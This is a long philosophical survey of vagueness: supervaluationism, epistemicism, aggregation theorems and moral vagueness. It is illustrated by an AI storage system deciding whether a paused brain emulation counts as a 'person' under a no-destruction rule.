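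Supervaluationists can use the word "determinately" to state their view about heaps more carefully. They can say that there is determinately a smallest heap, but that no particular number is determinately the number of grains in it. Similarly, if a will requires the executor to give a niece one of two clocks and lets him choose which, he must give her a clock, but he doesn't have to give her either one in particular.

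Some familiar rules of inference then fail, including the classical rule of conditional proof. If P is true on every precisification, so is "determinately P", so arguing from "the file is a person" to "the file is determinately a person" never takes us from a truth to something untrue. Conditional proof would then let us conclude "if the file is a person, it is determinately a person". But this conclusion isn't true, because on the capacity precisification the file is a person without being determinately one.

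Proof by contradiction fails too. Suppose the file is a borderline case, and consider this argument:

1. Assume that the file is a person.
2. Then it is determinately a person.
3. But it is a borderline case, so it is not determinately a person.
4. This is a contradiction, so the file is not a person.

A matching argument that starts from "the file is not a person" would show that the file is a person. If both arguments worked, there could be no borderline cases, so supervaluationists have to reject step 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also have to give up contraposition, the rule that if Q follows from P, then not-P follows from not-Q. An AI would be relying on this rule if it deleted the file after reasoning that the file is not determinately a person and therefore is not a person.

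Keefe uses "determinately" to answer the complaints about "or" and "there is", and Dinis reports that she has to accept substitutes for some classical rules. Varzi thinks supervaluationists can avoid this. He lists seven definitions of a valid argument. Usually, supervaluationists call an argument valid if its conclusion is true on every precisification whenever its premises are all true on every precisification. Varzi prefers to check precisifications one at a time, so an argument is valid if, on each precisification, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. The step from line 1 to line 2 is then invalid because it fails on the capacity precisification, and supervaluationists can keep the classical rules.

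Williamson objected that this definition is unfaithful to supervaluationism because it makes no use of truth on all precisifications. Varzi replied that people often reason from premises they know to be unsettled. For example, I may not know exactly what "small" covers, but I can still reason that if x is small and y is shorter than x, then y is small too. An AI thinking about the emulation would need to reason this way about what would follow if the file were a person and what would follow if it were not. Varzi's definition seems better suited to that task.

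Supervaluationists also have to respond to Williamson's proof of bivalence, which depends on the principle that "P" is true if and only if P. Fine distinguishes two notions of truth. The first obeys the principle and is exactly as vague as the statement it is applied to. The second is the ordinary notion, which he thinks is determinate truth in the first sense. A supervaluationist can therefore accept Williamson's proof for the first, vaguer notion and reject its premises for the ordinary one.

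### Which precisifications are admissible?

If the precisifications put the smallest heap anywhere from 4,150 to 4,250 grains, then 4,250 grains determinately make a heap, while 4,249 are a borderline case. Supervaluationists wanted to avoid a sharp boundary between heaps and non-heaps, but they seem to have two sharp boundaries instead, one at each end of the borderline region. Domosławski had this kind of boundary in mind when he argued that supervaluationists already rely on usage to draw a precise line.

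Their usual reply is that "admissible" is vague too. To allow for this, Fine describes a series of choices. We first choose an admissible precisification. Since there is more than one, we choose an admissible set of them, and since it may be unclear which set is right, we choose a set of sets, and so on. "Determinately true" then means true on every admissible way of making these choices. A statement can therefore be determinately true without being determinately determinately true, so the boundary of the clear cases can itself be vague.

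Fine admits that this leaves a puzzle. If the series of choices rests on a definite set of precisifications, we can define truth as truth on all of them. This notion has a sharp edge, because even the slightest doubt about a case makes it a clear borderline case. If there is no definite set, what our words mean is itself vague. Some philosophers deny that vagueness has higher levels, pointing out that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher levels reply that repeating "borderline" is confusing but meaningful. *Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness* argues that Keefe's version of supervaluationism handles ordinary vagueness well but cannot deal with this problem.

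Most uncertainty about the list of precisifications does not affect the emulation's status. However many were added, the file would still count as a person on at least one and not on others. But its status does depend on whether the capacity precisification is admissible. Without it, the file is determinately not a person, and the rule permits the AI to delete it. If it is unclear whether this precisification is admissible, it is also unclear whether the file is a borderline case. An AI with a special procedure for borderline cases might then have no settled answer about when to use that procedure.

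Fine has since given up supervaluationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2020 that nothing is a borderline case in isolation. If you have to judge every member of a series from clear non-heaps to clear heaps, you must suspend judgment somewhere, but there is no particular pile about which you must suspend it. The encyclopedia mentions a possible counterexample. It is unclear whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him, even without any such series. The emulation is more like the two-headed man than like a pile in the middle of a series. It is a hard case because completeness, activity and capacity normally go together in people, but the emulation has some without the others.

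All of this concerns semantic indeterminacy, in which words don't settle a question about a definite world. The world itself might also be indeterminate. Fine's example is "I see many stars", said by someone pressing a hand against his eyes. This could be a vague description of a precise experience or a precise description of a vague one, and he thinks excluded middle would fail in the second case. In 1978 Gareth Evans argued briefly against vague objects. Suppose it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*, even though both names are precise. Since *a* is determinately identical to *a*, if *b* is the same thing, then *b* is also determinately identical to *a*, so the identity is not indeterminate. Some logicians reject steps in this argument. The emulation example avoids the dispute because the only open question in it is whether "person" applies.

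### Counting precisifications as votes

Requiring truth on every precisification may seem too strict, because a majority often settles disputes between people. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) investigates the alternatives using the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how a court or an expert panel can combine its members' opinions. It treats each precisification as a "perspective" from which every statement is either true or false, in line with classical logic. An aggregation function combines the verdicts from all the perspectives into one overall set.

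Suppose that the storage system must keep any file that is both private and valuable, and that there are three perspectives on a certain file. The table below follows one by List and colleagues, with these two words filled in:

| | Private | Valuable | Private and valuable | Private or not private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective 1 | True | True | True | True |
| Perspective 2 | True | False | False | True |
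| Perspective 3 | False | True | False | True |
| Majority | True | True | False | True |
| Perspective 1 alone | True | True | True | True |
| Supervaluationism | Neither | Neither | Neither | True |
| Subvaluationism | Both | Both | Both | True |

The majority verdicts contradict each other. By majority, the file is private and the file is valuable, but it is not both. Relying on perspective 1 alone gives consistent answers but ignores the other two perspectives. Subvaluationism, the mirror image of supervaluationism, counts a statement as true if it is true from at least one perspective and false if it is false from at least one, so "the paused emulation is a person" is both true and false.

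List and colleagues propose five conditions on an aggregation function:

1. It works for every possible combination of classical verdicts.
2. Anything that follows logically from true statements is also true.
3. If the verdicts from all perspectives are the same on every statement, those are the overall verdicts.
4. The overall verdict on a statement depends only on the verdicts on that statement from each perspective, not on verdicts about other statements.
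5. Every perspective can make a difference to the overall result in at least one possible situation.

They prove that supervaluationism is the only function that meets all five conditions. They do this by working out which groups of perspectives are enough to make a statement true overall. Under majority rule, perspectives 1 and 2 are enough for "the file is private", and perspectives 1 and 3 are enough for "the file is valuable". By the second condition, "the file is private and valuable" must then also be true overall, but it is true only from perspective 1. So perspective 1 would have to be enough on its own, which majority rule does not allow.

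If two groups of perspectives are each enough to make a statement true overall, so are the perspectives they share. So if the number of perspectives is finite, there is a smallest group that is enough, and a statement is true overall exactly when it is true from every perspective in that group. The group can't be empty, because then statements false from every perspective would be true overall. By the fifth condition, it must include every perspective. Truth overall is therefore truth from every perspective, as supervaluationists say.

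Suppose we also want overall truth to be classical, so that every statement is either true or false, and none is both. List and colleagues show that no function can meet this demand together with the other conditions. If the smallest group contains two perspectives with different verdicts on a statement, neither the statement nor its negation is true overall. We can rule out such gaps only if the group contains just one perspective, and then no other perspective ever affects what is true overall.

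Dropping the fifth condition makes classical truth possible again, but only as a "dictatorship", where a single perspective fixes every verdict. List and colleagues match this to epistemicism, with the one correct precisification as the dictator. Their result is closely related to Kenneth Arrow's proof that, under certain conditions, the only way to combine individual rankings of three or more options is to follow a single voter. Dictatorship and epistemicism match well in structure, but List and colleagues' result shows only that some precisification of "person" must be the correct one if all the conditions hold. To explain what makes it correct, an epistemicist still has to appeal to usage, naturalness or arbitrary reference.

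The theorems don't settle the choice between supervaluationism and epistemicism either, because each side can reject one of the conditions. Other theories violate different ones. Kleene's logic violates the fourth, since it works out the verdict on a compound statement from the verdicts on its parts. If we replace the second condition with its mirror image, the only function left is subvaluationism. The mirror image says roughly that a statement is untrue if its denial follows from the denials of untrue statements. Fine thought the choice between "neither true nor false" and "both true and false" might be purely verbal, but he argued that the notion of truth that leaves gaps is the one that matters for assertion.

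Weakening the second condition would also allow verdicts to be decided by large majorities. If it never takes more than three statements to produce a contradiction, the overall verdicts stay consistent when a statement must be true from more than two-thirds of the perspectives to be accepted. Three of the four precisifications exclude the paused emulation, so under this rule it would not be a person. But the AI could then have to accept two statements without accepting their conjunction. List and colleagues also show that a simple majority gives consistent verdicts if we can order the perspectives so that, for every statement, those from which it is true are all on one side of those from which it is false.

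The precisifications of "person" cannot be lined up in this way, as two other emulations illustrate. Both can remember and converse when run. One is complete but paused, and counts as a person on the completeness and capacity precisifications. The other is running but incomplete, and counts as a person on the activity and capacity precisifications. Each pair would have to occupy one end of a line of four. Because the pairs differ, they would have to be at opposite ends and share no member, but both include capacity.

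All of these results take the list of perspectives as given, so they don't help with the vagueness of "admissible". They also don't settle whether an AI should keep or delete a file when the overall verdict is "neither", which is a question about choice rather than truth.

The number of perspectives also matters. "Person" could have infinitely many precisifications, for instance if the fraction of a brain that an emulation must contain could be any number within some range. List and colleagues prove that supervaluationism is still the only function that meets the five conditions in such a case, but the theorem about dictatorship no longer holds. Some functions then make every statement true or false overall without following any single perspective, though nobody can construct one explicitly. List and colleagues leave open how this bears on Williamson's theory.

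## Do moral words fit either theory?

Philosophers developed both theories with words like "bald" and "heap" in mind. On either theory, people could move the boundary of "bald", or at least its unclear region, by using the word a little differently. This is harder to believe of "permissible" or "wrong". If everyone started to call slightly bigger lies "permissible", we would normally conclude that people had become more tolerant of lying, not that the word had changed its meaning.

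### Moral Twin Earth

In 1992, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this intuition into a thought experiment now known as Moral Twin Earth. Sud (2019) adapts it to vagueness in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*. In the adapted version, a community speaks a language like English, except that its members apply "wrong" to slightly different acts. They are more willing than we are to accept cutting off one person's arm to save several lives. But they use the word for the same purpose as we do, since they blame people who do what they call "wrong".

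Suppose one of these twins says that it is not wrong to cut off an arm to save five people, and we say that it is. We seem to disagree. But if the twins' word stood for a slightly different property from ours, both statements could be true, and we would be talking past each other, like an American and an Englishman arguing about whether football players may use their hands. By contrast, if the twins applied "bald" to men with a little more hair than we do, we would just say that their word covers more men.

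So "wrong" seems to have semantic stability, the opposite of semantic plasticity. This is a problem for Williamson, who argues that we can't know where a boundary lies because a change in usage could easily have moved it. It is also a problem for the usual version of supervaluationism, in which the range of precisifications changes with usage. If everyone stopped hesitating and called it permissible to cut off an arm to save five people, a precisification of "permissible" that excluded this act would no longer respect the clear cases.

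The thought experiment isn't decisive. We and the twins would disagree about whom to blame even if our words had different meanings, and this may be the only disagreement we notice. But this explanation implies that we and the twins are talking about different things when we use the word "wrong", which many people who believe in moral facts would find hard to accept.

### Schoenfield's argument

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that if robust moral realism is true and morality is vague, the vagueness is ontic, or in the world. By this she means that it would remain even for beings who knew everything and spoke a perfect language, one with exactly the words needed to describe how things fundamentally are. Robust moral realism is the view that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world, whatever anyone thinks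 about them.

One of Schoenfield's examples is a series of cases in which you cut off someone's arm to save other people, with the number saved rising from one to a billion. The act is impermissible when it saves one person and permissible when it saves a billion, but no particular number in between looks like the point where it becomes permissible. Some moral theories avoid such cases. For instance, a theory that only ranks acts as better or worse doesn't classify them as permissible or impermissible. But Schoenfield expects most plausible theories to have some such cases.

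Schoenfield first considers the view that small changes in usage alter what "permissible" refers to. In her example, Cheryl is pregnant, and she and her partner are agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how people in their community use the word. The couple, who are experts in the philosophy of language, find that the data fit only those precisifications on which the abortion is permissible, so they conclude that it is. Schoenfield thinks this is absurd. What other people call "permissible" might be evidence of what is permissible, as testimony is, but learning how people use a word should not by itself settle a moral question. Similar data on "bald" would settle a question about baldness.

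She then considers the view that small changes in usage don't affect what "permissible" refers to. Most vague words are not stable in this way, so the stability needs explaining, and she first tries naturalness. If one precise property is much more natural than its rivals, "permissible" could refer to it however people use the word, but then the word would be precise. Suppose instead that several properties are equally natural. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park, and the longest he may look away is between 30 and 40 seconds, depending on which property "permissible" refers to. What happens if people come to agree firmly that 38 seconds is too long?

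If their agreement rules out the candidates that allow 38 seconds, usage has changed the meaning, and the anthropologist is useful again. If it rules out nothing, "permissible" would stay vague even if everyone agreed without hesitation about every case. Schoenfield cannot see what could make the word precise in that case, even in a perfect language, so she concludes that the vagueness comes from the world.

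Epistemicism does no better in her view. Williamson's version requires the meanings of moral words to shift with usage, so it has the same problem with the anthropologist. Sorensen says that borderline truths are unknowable because nothing makes them true. But he assumes that we know ordinary facts through causal contact with whatever makes them true, and realists don't usually think we learn moral truths that way. If what a moral word refers to is as arbitrary as the result of a lottery, it is hard to see why it should motivate anyone to do or avoid anything.

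If Schoenfield is right, the question of whether the storage system may delete the paused emulation's file might have no answer, even for someone who knew everything about the emulation and spoke a perfect language. But she argues only by eliminating alternatives, and admits she may have missed some. She also does not defend ontic vagueness, so anyone who finds it incoherent can treat her argument as a reason to give up robust realism or to deny that morality is vague.

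### What the anthropologist can tell Cheryl

Abasnezhad (2019), in *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness*, replies that survey data could never settle a borderline case. If nearly everyone calls the abortion permissible, it was not a borderline case, and Cheryl did not know how people use the word. She would be like someone who can't decide whether a man of 195 centimetres is tall. If speakers are divided, the survey only confirms that the rules for the word leave the case open. It would also be vague how large a majority would settle the matter.

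This is a good answer for cases that really are borderline. But Cheryl's case was clear, though she was unsure about it, and the comparison with "tall" doesn't seem to fit. Someone who cannot decide whether 195 centimetres is tall has not mastered the word, whereas a person can speak perfect English and still agonise over an abortion that everyone around her calls permissible. We would expect such doubt if usage did not fix the answer.

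In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, Hawthorne (2022) defends Williamson differently. Williamson denies that anyone can work out a word's meaning from its use, so Cheryl could know everything in the folders and still not know where the boundary lies. Even if she learned which property "permissible" refers to, she might not know whether this abortion has that property. To settle the question, she would need a being who knew exactly how meaning depends on usage and the environment, and who could survey both in microscopic detail. Hawthorne says that if such a being told her the abortion was permissible, she would of course treat the question as settled, and that this would not be absurd.

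Hawthorne's defence therefore depends on Kerr and Scharp being wrong about what usage data can reveal. If they are right, an AI trained on a vast record of human language could do what the anthropologist's clients do in Schoenfield's story, and her objection to epistemicism about moral words would regain its force.

Hawthorne's reply also does not affect the Moral Twin Earth argument, because the twins still seem to contradict us whether or not anyone can calculate what their words mean. He does show that stability has limits. A long chain of communities, each using "morally good" almost exactly as its neighbour does, could lead from ours to one where the phrase means "made of gorgonzola". Two neighbours somewhere in the chain must mean different things by it, however natural a property goodness is. A believer in stability can accept this and say that we are far from any such point.

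But Hawthorne points out that if we are nowhere near one, a follower of Williamson shouldn't call "permissible" vague. We would be ignorant of some moral facts, as we may be ignorant of whether a certain animal is conscious. In Darryl's park, there would be a time limit that he cannot discover, but no moral vagueness. This position is consistent, but it means giving up the idea that "permissible" and "bald" are unclear for the same reason.

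Some philosophers still want an account on which the meanings of moral words can shift. Domosławski extends his defence of epistemicism to how moral words get their meanings. Wen (2024) argues in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness* that what these words refer to can change with our usage and with factors beyond our control, and tries to reconcile this with realism.

### Meaning fixed by a word's role

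Sud accepts that moral words are stable but denies that this makes the world itself vague. He uses Ralph Wedgwood and J. Robert G. Williams's theory that a moral word gets its reference from its role in reasoning. For example, we go from judging that an act is wrong to blaming whoever did it, and "wrong" refers to whatever property makes this step most rational. Being disapproved of by Donald Trump is a poor candidate, because blaming people for doing what Trump disapproves of is less rational.

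The twins move from "wrong" to blame as we do, so their word refers to whatever ours does, whichever acts they apply it to. Sud's explanation of stability differs from one based on naturalness because it gives people's habits of applying a word no role in determining what the word refers to, even as a tiebreaker. On the naturalness view, those habits have some role, so when several properties are equally natural, a small change in the habits determines which one the word refers to.

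Ties also make the word vague. Suppose two precise properties, wrong-1 and wrong-2, differ only in that cutting off an arm to save five people is wrong-1 but not wrong-2. Sud finds it incredible that blaming people for wrong-1 acts should be determinately more rational than blaming them for wrong-2 acts. Either the two properties are equally good candidates for the meaning of "wrong", or "blame" and "rational" are too vague to determine which is better. In both cases, "wrong" is stable but semantically indeterminate.

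Schoenfield anticipated a reply based on this theory of meaning. She argued that the moral words of a perfect language would also refer to whatever properties make certain practical inferences correct, so if it is unsettled which properties those are, even the perfect language is vague. Abasnezhad objects that this assumes what she has to prove, namely that the vagueness of ordinary language carries over to the perfect one.

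Sud makes a similar point with two invented words, "elecuark" and "quarton". One means "electron" and the other means "quark", but nobody has decided which is which. Both words refer to fundamental things, yet "this is an elecuark" may be unsettled. The fault is obviously in the language rather than in the particles, because we could describe the same particles with words that have definite meanings. In the same way, a perfect language could have separate words for wrong-1 and wrong-2, even if no human could learn to speak it.

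A realist who gives this reply must accept a great many precise moral properties that barely differ. Sud admits that this may be unattractive, but says that anyone who combines realism with a semantic theory of vagueness was already committed to it. So stability alone doesn't show that moral vagueness is in the world. Someone who finds it absurd that reality contains both wrong-1 and wrong-2 may still prefer Schoenfield's conclusion, but for a reason unrelated to Moral Twin Earth.

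### Unknowable duties and unhelpful words

Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, asks what each theory implies for ethics. Suppose you promised to meet a friend at seven and are running late. If epistemicism is true, there is an exact number of cents you must be willing to spend on a taxi, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could discover that number. Some philosophers think a moral fact must be able to guide action, and a fact nobody can know seems unable to do so.

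Hawthorne answers that we can reach unknowable moral facts without assuming epistemicism:

1. Darryl may look away from his daughter for one second.
2. He may not look away for 300 seconds.
3. So for some number n, he may look away for n seconds but not for n + 1.
4. Nobody is in a position to know of any number that it is this one.
5. So there is a moral truth that nobody is in a position to know.

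The step to line 3 uses only classical logic, which supervaluationists keep. Anyone who rejects line 5 needs a different logic, and Hawthorne complains that Dougherty and Constantinescu do not supply one. He also doubts that unknowable facts are useless in practice, because people can fear that an act is impermissible and take precautions.

Dougherty's other worry about epistemicism is a moral version of the problem about two emulations that differ by one synapse. If breaking someone's toe is acceptable when it also gives her n milliseconds of pleasure, but wrong when it gives her one millisecond less, perhaps the line between right and wrong acts matters less than we thought. Constantinescu goes further, arguing that it would be unjust to blame one person and not another because of a nanosecond's difference. But Hawthorne argues that everyone who keeps classical logic has to accept some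 such line.

Semantic theories face a different problem. If "permissible" has many precisifications, then many slightly different sets of acts are equally good candidates for the permissible ones, and none has what Dougherty calls a "special ethical glow". He also doubts that semantic theories capture what is troubling about a hard moral case. If you are unsure whether to call a patch of colour red, learning that the conventions for "red" leave it open gives you nothing more to worry about. But if you must decide whether to destroy a nineteen-week fetus, you still don't know what to do after learning that the conventions for "permissible" leave the question open.

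### Moral language without moral facts

Dougherty contrasts Schoenfield's kind of realism with views on which moral facts depend on human attitudes or conventions. On these views, "permissible" may be much more like "bald", and people who hold them have less reason to find Cheryl's folders absurd.

Expressivists deny that the function of moral statements is to describe facts. On their view, someone who calls an act wrong expresses an attitude such as disapproval. They can easily explain Moral Twin Earth, because we and the twins disapprove of different things. Vagueness is harder for them to explain, because a borderline statement is usually supposed to differ from a clear one in whether it is true, and, as Gamester points out, it is hard to see how expressivists can make sense of this. *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism* argues that they cannot adequately account for vagueness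 in ethics.

Gamester thinks expressivists can account for moral vagueness. He proposes that it is a kind of resistance to inquiry, so that a question is borderline when investigating it gets us nowhere. This fits the usual experience of borderline cases, and an expressivist can accept it without first deciding whether the vagueness lies in language, knowledge or the world. But some questions resist inquiry without being vague. Schoenfield's example of ordinary ignorance is the number of stars in the universe, which people may never find out. An account based on inquiry has to distinguish such ignorance from vagueness.

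An expressivist would treat the question of whether the storage system may destroy the file as a question about what to approve of. The system could not answer it by consulting usage data or learning another fact about the file.

### Does the argument reach "person" and "harm"?

The AI's rule contains the word "person" but doesn't mention what is permissible. Sud suggests that "being a person" and "being conscious" are probably stable too, whereas Dougherty considers the view that "person" is descriptive and vague in the way "red" is. Repeating the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment with "person" suggests that both views are partly right.

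Suppose twins apply the word "person" to paused emulations and we do not. If they also treat whatever they call a "person" as we treat people, so that they refuse to delete the files and put anyone who does on trial, we seem to disagree with them about something important. But if they mainly use the word to work out how many passengers a lift can carry or how many names belong in a census, there is nothing to argue about, because their word just covers more things than ours.

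So "person" seems stable when people use it to say how they must treat something, and it seems to shift when they use it to sort or count. In ordinary speech, people use it both ways at once. An epistemicist or supervaluationist can handle the descriptive use the same way as "bald", and the stability argument applies only to the moral use.

"Harm" seems less stable than "wrong", even when people use it to criticise. Suppose the twins call the sore arm after a vaccination a harm, and we say it is too slight to count. They might add that the harm is justified, and then agree with us about which vaccinations people should give. We would then differ only in how we describe the sore arm. The same adjustment is not possible with "permissible", because an act's justification already bears on whether it is permissible. The twins cannot call an act impermissible and then add that it is fine to do.

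The same test works for "person". If the twins call the file a person and we don't, but we all think it may be deleted, our disagreement may be merely verbal. It is more than verbal if they would keep the file and we would delete it.

Similarly, suppose the anthropologist reports that most speakers would count the file as a person. This would help the AI work out what the rule's writer probably meant. But neither this report nor a report that most speakers would not count it as a person would reassure an engineer who was worried about destroying someone.

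### When "person" shifts and "may not be destroyed" does not

Even if "person" is vague, that may not explain why it is unclear whether the AI may delete the file. Dougherty discusses a similar argument about a nineteen-week embryo. On this argument, the vagueness of "person" makes the embryo a borderline case of a person, and so it seems to be a borderline case of something one may destroy. He objects that we need a reason why the conventions for a descriptive word should affect a moral one. The embryo is like a zygote in some important respects and like a newborn in others. These similarities could make it hard to say whether it is a person and whether one may destroy it, without either difficulty explaining the other.

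He allows that the explanation works if what is permissible depends on a text that contains the word, such as a law or a religious code. The AI's rule is such a text, so the vagueness of "person" makes it unclear whether the rule permits deleting the file. It doesn't follow that this vagueness is why it is unclear whether deleting the file is morally permissible.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose two towns give their storage systems the same rule, "do not destroy a person". In Ashby, people apply "person" only to emulations that are running. In Barton, people have grown used to keeping stored relatives, and they apply "person" to any emulation that would remember and converse when run. Each town has the same kind of paused, incomplete file, and each town's AI knows exactly what "person" means locally. Suppose also that "may not be destroyed" does not vary between the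 towns, and that the loss of 100 units applies to destroying something that may not be destroyed.

| | If the file may be destroyed | If the file may not be destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby: the rule permits deletion, so the AI deletes | 10 | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| Barton: the rule forbids deletion, so the AI keeps the file | 0 | 0 |

If Ashby gradually came to talk like Barton, its AI would stop deleting such files. This would lose 10 units if destroying the files is permissible and avoid a loss of 90 if it is not. The files themselves would not change. Each AI can work out which row it is in if it knows precisely where the boundary of "person" lies, but it can't work out which column from that alone.

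In the original version of the example, the 100 units depended on whether the file was a person. If "person" shifts with usage, an AI that calculates this way would value the deletion at 10 in Ashby and −90 in Barton, although it would destroy the same thing in both towns. This might be acceptable if the 100 units were only a penalty for breaking the rule, but it would be a mistake if they were meant to measure what is lost when the file is deleted.

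A supervaluationist might object that it is a penumbral connection that persons may not be destroyed, so every admissible precisification must draw the boundaries of "person" and "may not be destroyed" in the same place. But then usage could not move one boundary without moving the other. Either "person" would be as stable as "may not be destroyed", or Ashby and Barton would differ about what may be destroyed just because they talk differently. It seems better to treat the connection as a moral claim. People who argue about whether a soldier may kill an enemy in war agree that the enemy is a person, and neither side has misunderstood the word.

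The columns may be vague as well. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty describes a zygote that grows in an artificial incubator into a child who can survive on its own. At some stage we give it a higher moral status than a cat, and he asks whether there is a specific millisecond when it gains that status. Someone who had to choose between ending its life and ending the cat's would face this question even in a language with no word for "person". If Schoenfield is right, Ashby and Barton could each make "person" perfectly precise, and it might still be unsettled whether either of them may delete the paused emulation.

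## Can an unsettled boundary be treated as uncertainty, and if so about facts or about morality?

Whatever the right account of "person" is, the storage system has to keep the paused emulation or delete it. The simplest proposal is to treat whether the file is a person as another uncertainty, like those people face in everyday choices. The system would then need no special method for borderline cases.

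Williams tests this proposal on the two versions of the promise to Mary, one forgotten and the other borderline. If you are simply unsure in both versions whether you promised, then whatever rule for voting applies in the first also applies in the second. You normally handle uncertainty the same way whether it comes from a poor witness, a bad view or a weak memory.

### Wondering about something that has no answer

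It seems odd to wonder or gather evidence about a question that you know has no answer, and just as odd to hope for a particular answer. If you have forgotten what you said to Mary, you can hope that you didn't promise. If you know that there is no fact of the matter about whether you promised, you can still hope that she won't be angry, but you can't sensibly hope that you didn't promise.

Epistemicists can remove the oddness by denying that you know any such thing. On Williamson's view, there is an exact degree of drunkenness at which people can no longer make promises, and you had either reached it or not. You can hope that you had, just as you can hope that a lost letter never arrived. Nobody can find the boundary, so looking for it would be futile, but not confused. The AI could then compare expected values, as Jill does with her drugs.

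The feeling that there is nothing to wonder about may also come from thinking about trivial cases. The philosopher Ruth Chang imagines that Jack has to sort Herbert as bald or not bald. Herbert is a borderline case and nothing depends on the result, so Jack can toss a coin and forget about it. Williams (2016) replies in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* with the case of Alpha, who is about to enter a machine that will scramble her mind and body. It will be indeterminate whether she is the same person as Omega, who steps out. Somebody offers Alpha a holiday now if Omega does hard manual labour later. If Alpha is Omega, she will do the labour for her own holiday, but if she isn't, she is forcing someone else to do it. Alpha may know that there is no fact about which of these is true, but it would still seem callous to decide by tossing a coin.

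An engineer who learned that the word "person" leaves open whether the emulation is a person might keep worrying as before. Her worry doesn't prove that her uncertainty is ordinary, and Williams explains such worries differently. But we can't reject the proposal just because worrying about Herbert seems silly.

Moral Twin Earth is a more serious problem for basing the proposal on epistemicism, because it suggests that the boundary of "permissible" doesn't shift with usage. Williams finds a theory he developed with Elizabeth Barnes more promising. On this theory, some matters are unsettled in the world itself, though he has doubts about how Barnes and Ross Cameron apply it to the future. Suppose it is not yet settled whether flooding will stop the trains tomorrow. You can still be 30% confident that it will, and plan your journey accordingly. If this is right, ordinary uncertainty doesn't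 require a hidden fact. The comparison is imperfect because you will know by tomorrow evening whether the trains ran, whereas no later event will reveal whether the file was a person.

### A credence for the emulation

Suppose for now that the AI may treat the case as ordinary uncertainty, with a credence of 0.25 that the file is a person. The expected value of deleting the file is then

0.25 × (−90) + 0.75 × 10 = −15.

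Deleting the file would certainly save 10 units but has a 0.25 chance of losing 100, so its expected value is −15. Keeping the file is worth 0, so the AI should keep it, even though it thinks the file is probably not a person. If the AI's credence that the file is a person is p, deletion has an expected value of 10 − 100p, so deletion is better only if p is below 0.1.

The AI therefore doesn't need an exact credence, but it does need some reason to think that its credence should be above 0.1. It can't get one just by counting precisifications. The file is a person on one of the four precisifications. Suppose we split the biological one into ten versions that differ only over which other animals are persons. The file is then a person on one in thirteen, or about 0.077. If the AI used this share as its credence, deletion would be worth about 2.3, and the AI would delete the file without having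 learned anything new about emulations. We could restore the original share by splitting the other three in the same ten ways, but then we need a rule about how to split them. If "person" has infinitely many precisifications, there is no share until somebody decides how to measure them.

Even an exact count of the precisifications wouldn't show how likely each is to be correct. According to epistemicism, only one is correct, and the AI's credence in each should depend on the evidence for it. A detective with four suspects doesn't have to give each a 25% chance of being guilty. If the AI thought that the capacity to remember and converse was a much more natural dividing line than the others, it might reasonably give that precisification a credence of 0.6. Supervaluationists regard all four as admissible, but only in the sense that the word's meaning rules none of them out, which doesn't give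 each a one in four chance of being right.

Williams argues that how confident you should be in an unsettled claim depends on what being unsettled involves. If the claim is neither true nor false, you should have no confidence in it or its negation. If it is both, you should be fully confident of each. If truth comes in degrees, your confidence should match the claim's degree of truth. The AI's credences in "the file is a person" and "the file is not a person" would add up to 0 if neither were true and to 2 if both were, so it couldn't use them to calculate an expected value in the usual way. If truth comes in degrees, it could use 0.25, provided it had reason to think the claim was true to exactly that degree.

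An ordinary uncertain agent may not have an exact credence either. Some philosophers represent uncertainty with a range of credences instead. If the AI's range ran from 0.05 to 0.4, the expected value of deletion would run from 5 to −30, and the AI would need a further rule to decide.

### Facts or morality?

Jill knows how bad it would be to kill her patient, but not what the drugs do. Williams contrasts her case with that of a woman who could enter a simulation of her perfect life. We may know exactly what would happen to her there and still not know how good it would be, because we are unsure how much it matters that her friends would only be simulated. Williams thinks that such moral uncertainty makes no difference to what someone ought to do. On a simple version of his view, you should maximise expected value, using your credences about the facts but the outcomes' actual values, even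 if you don't know those values.

If an unsettled boundary can be treated as uncertainty, it matters a great deal whether that uncertainty is about facts or about morality. In Williams's example, an outcome is worth 1 if a vague condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and you think the two are equally likely. You can bring about this outcome or choose something with an expected value of 0.8. If your uncertainty is factual, the first option has an expected value of 0.5, so you should choose the second. If your uncertainty is moral, the first option is worth either 1 or 0, and you can't tell which. You ought to choose it if it is worth 1 and reject it if it is worth 0.

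The same goes for the emulation. If the AI's uncertainty is factual, deletion is worth −15 and the AI should keep the file. If it is moral, deletion is worth either −90 or 10, whatever the AI's credences. If deletion is worth 10, the AI should delete the file even if it is 90% confident that doing so would be a terrible wrong.

Williams is inclined to think the uncertainty is factual if epistemicism is true, but he knows of no compelling argument either way. One reason to call it moral is that the AI can know everything about the file and still not know how bad deleting it would be. The AI seems to be unsure which of two precise value functions is correct, one that assigns deletion −90 and one that assigns it 10. One reason to call it factual is that the AI already knows the rule, which is not to destroy a person, and is only unsure how to apply it. We can describe this as uncertainty between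 two physically identical outcomes that differ only in whether the AI has destroyed a person, and the rule gives each outcome a definite value.

The origin of the rule is another reason to call the uncertainty factual. Suppose you promise your family not to work at weekends, then do something that is a borderline case of work. Williams would call your uncertainty about whether you kept the promise factual, because the vague word comes from your promise and not from morality. The AI's rule is similar because its operators chose the words, though the AI could also be uncertain whether deleting the file is morally permissible.

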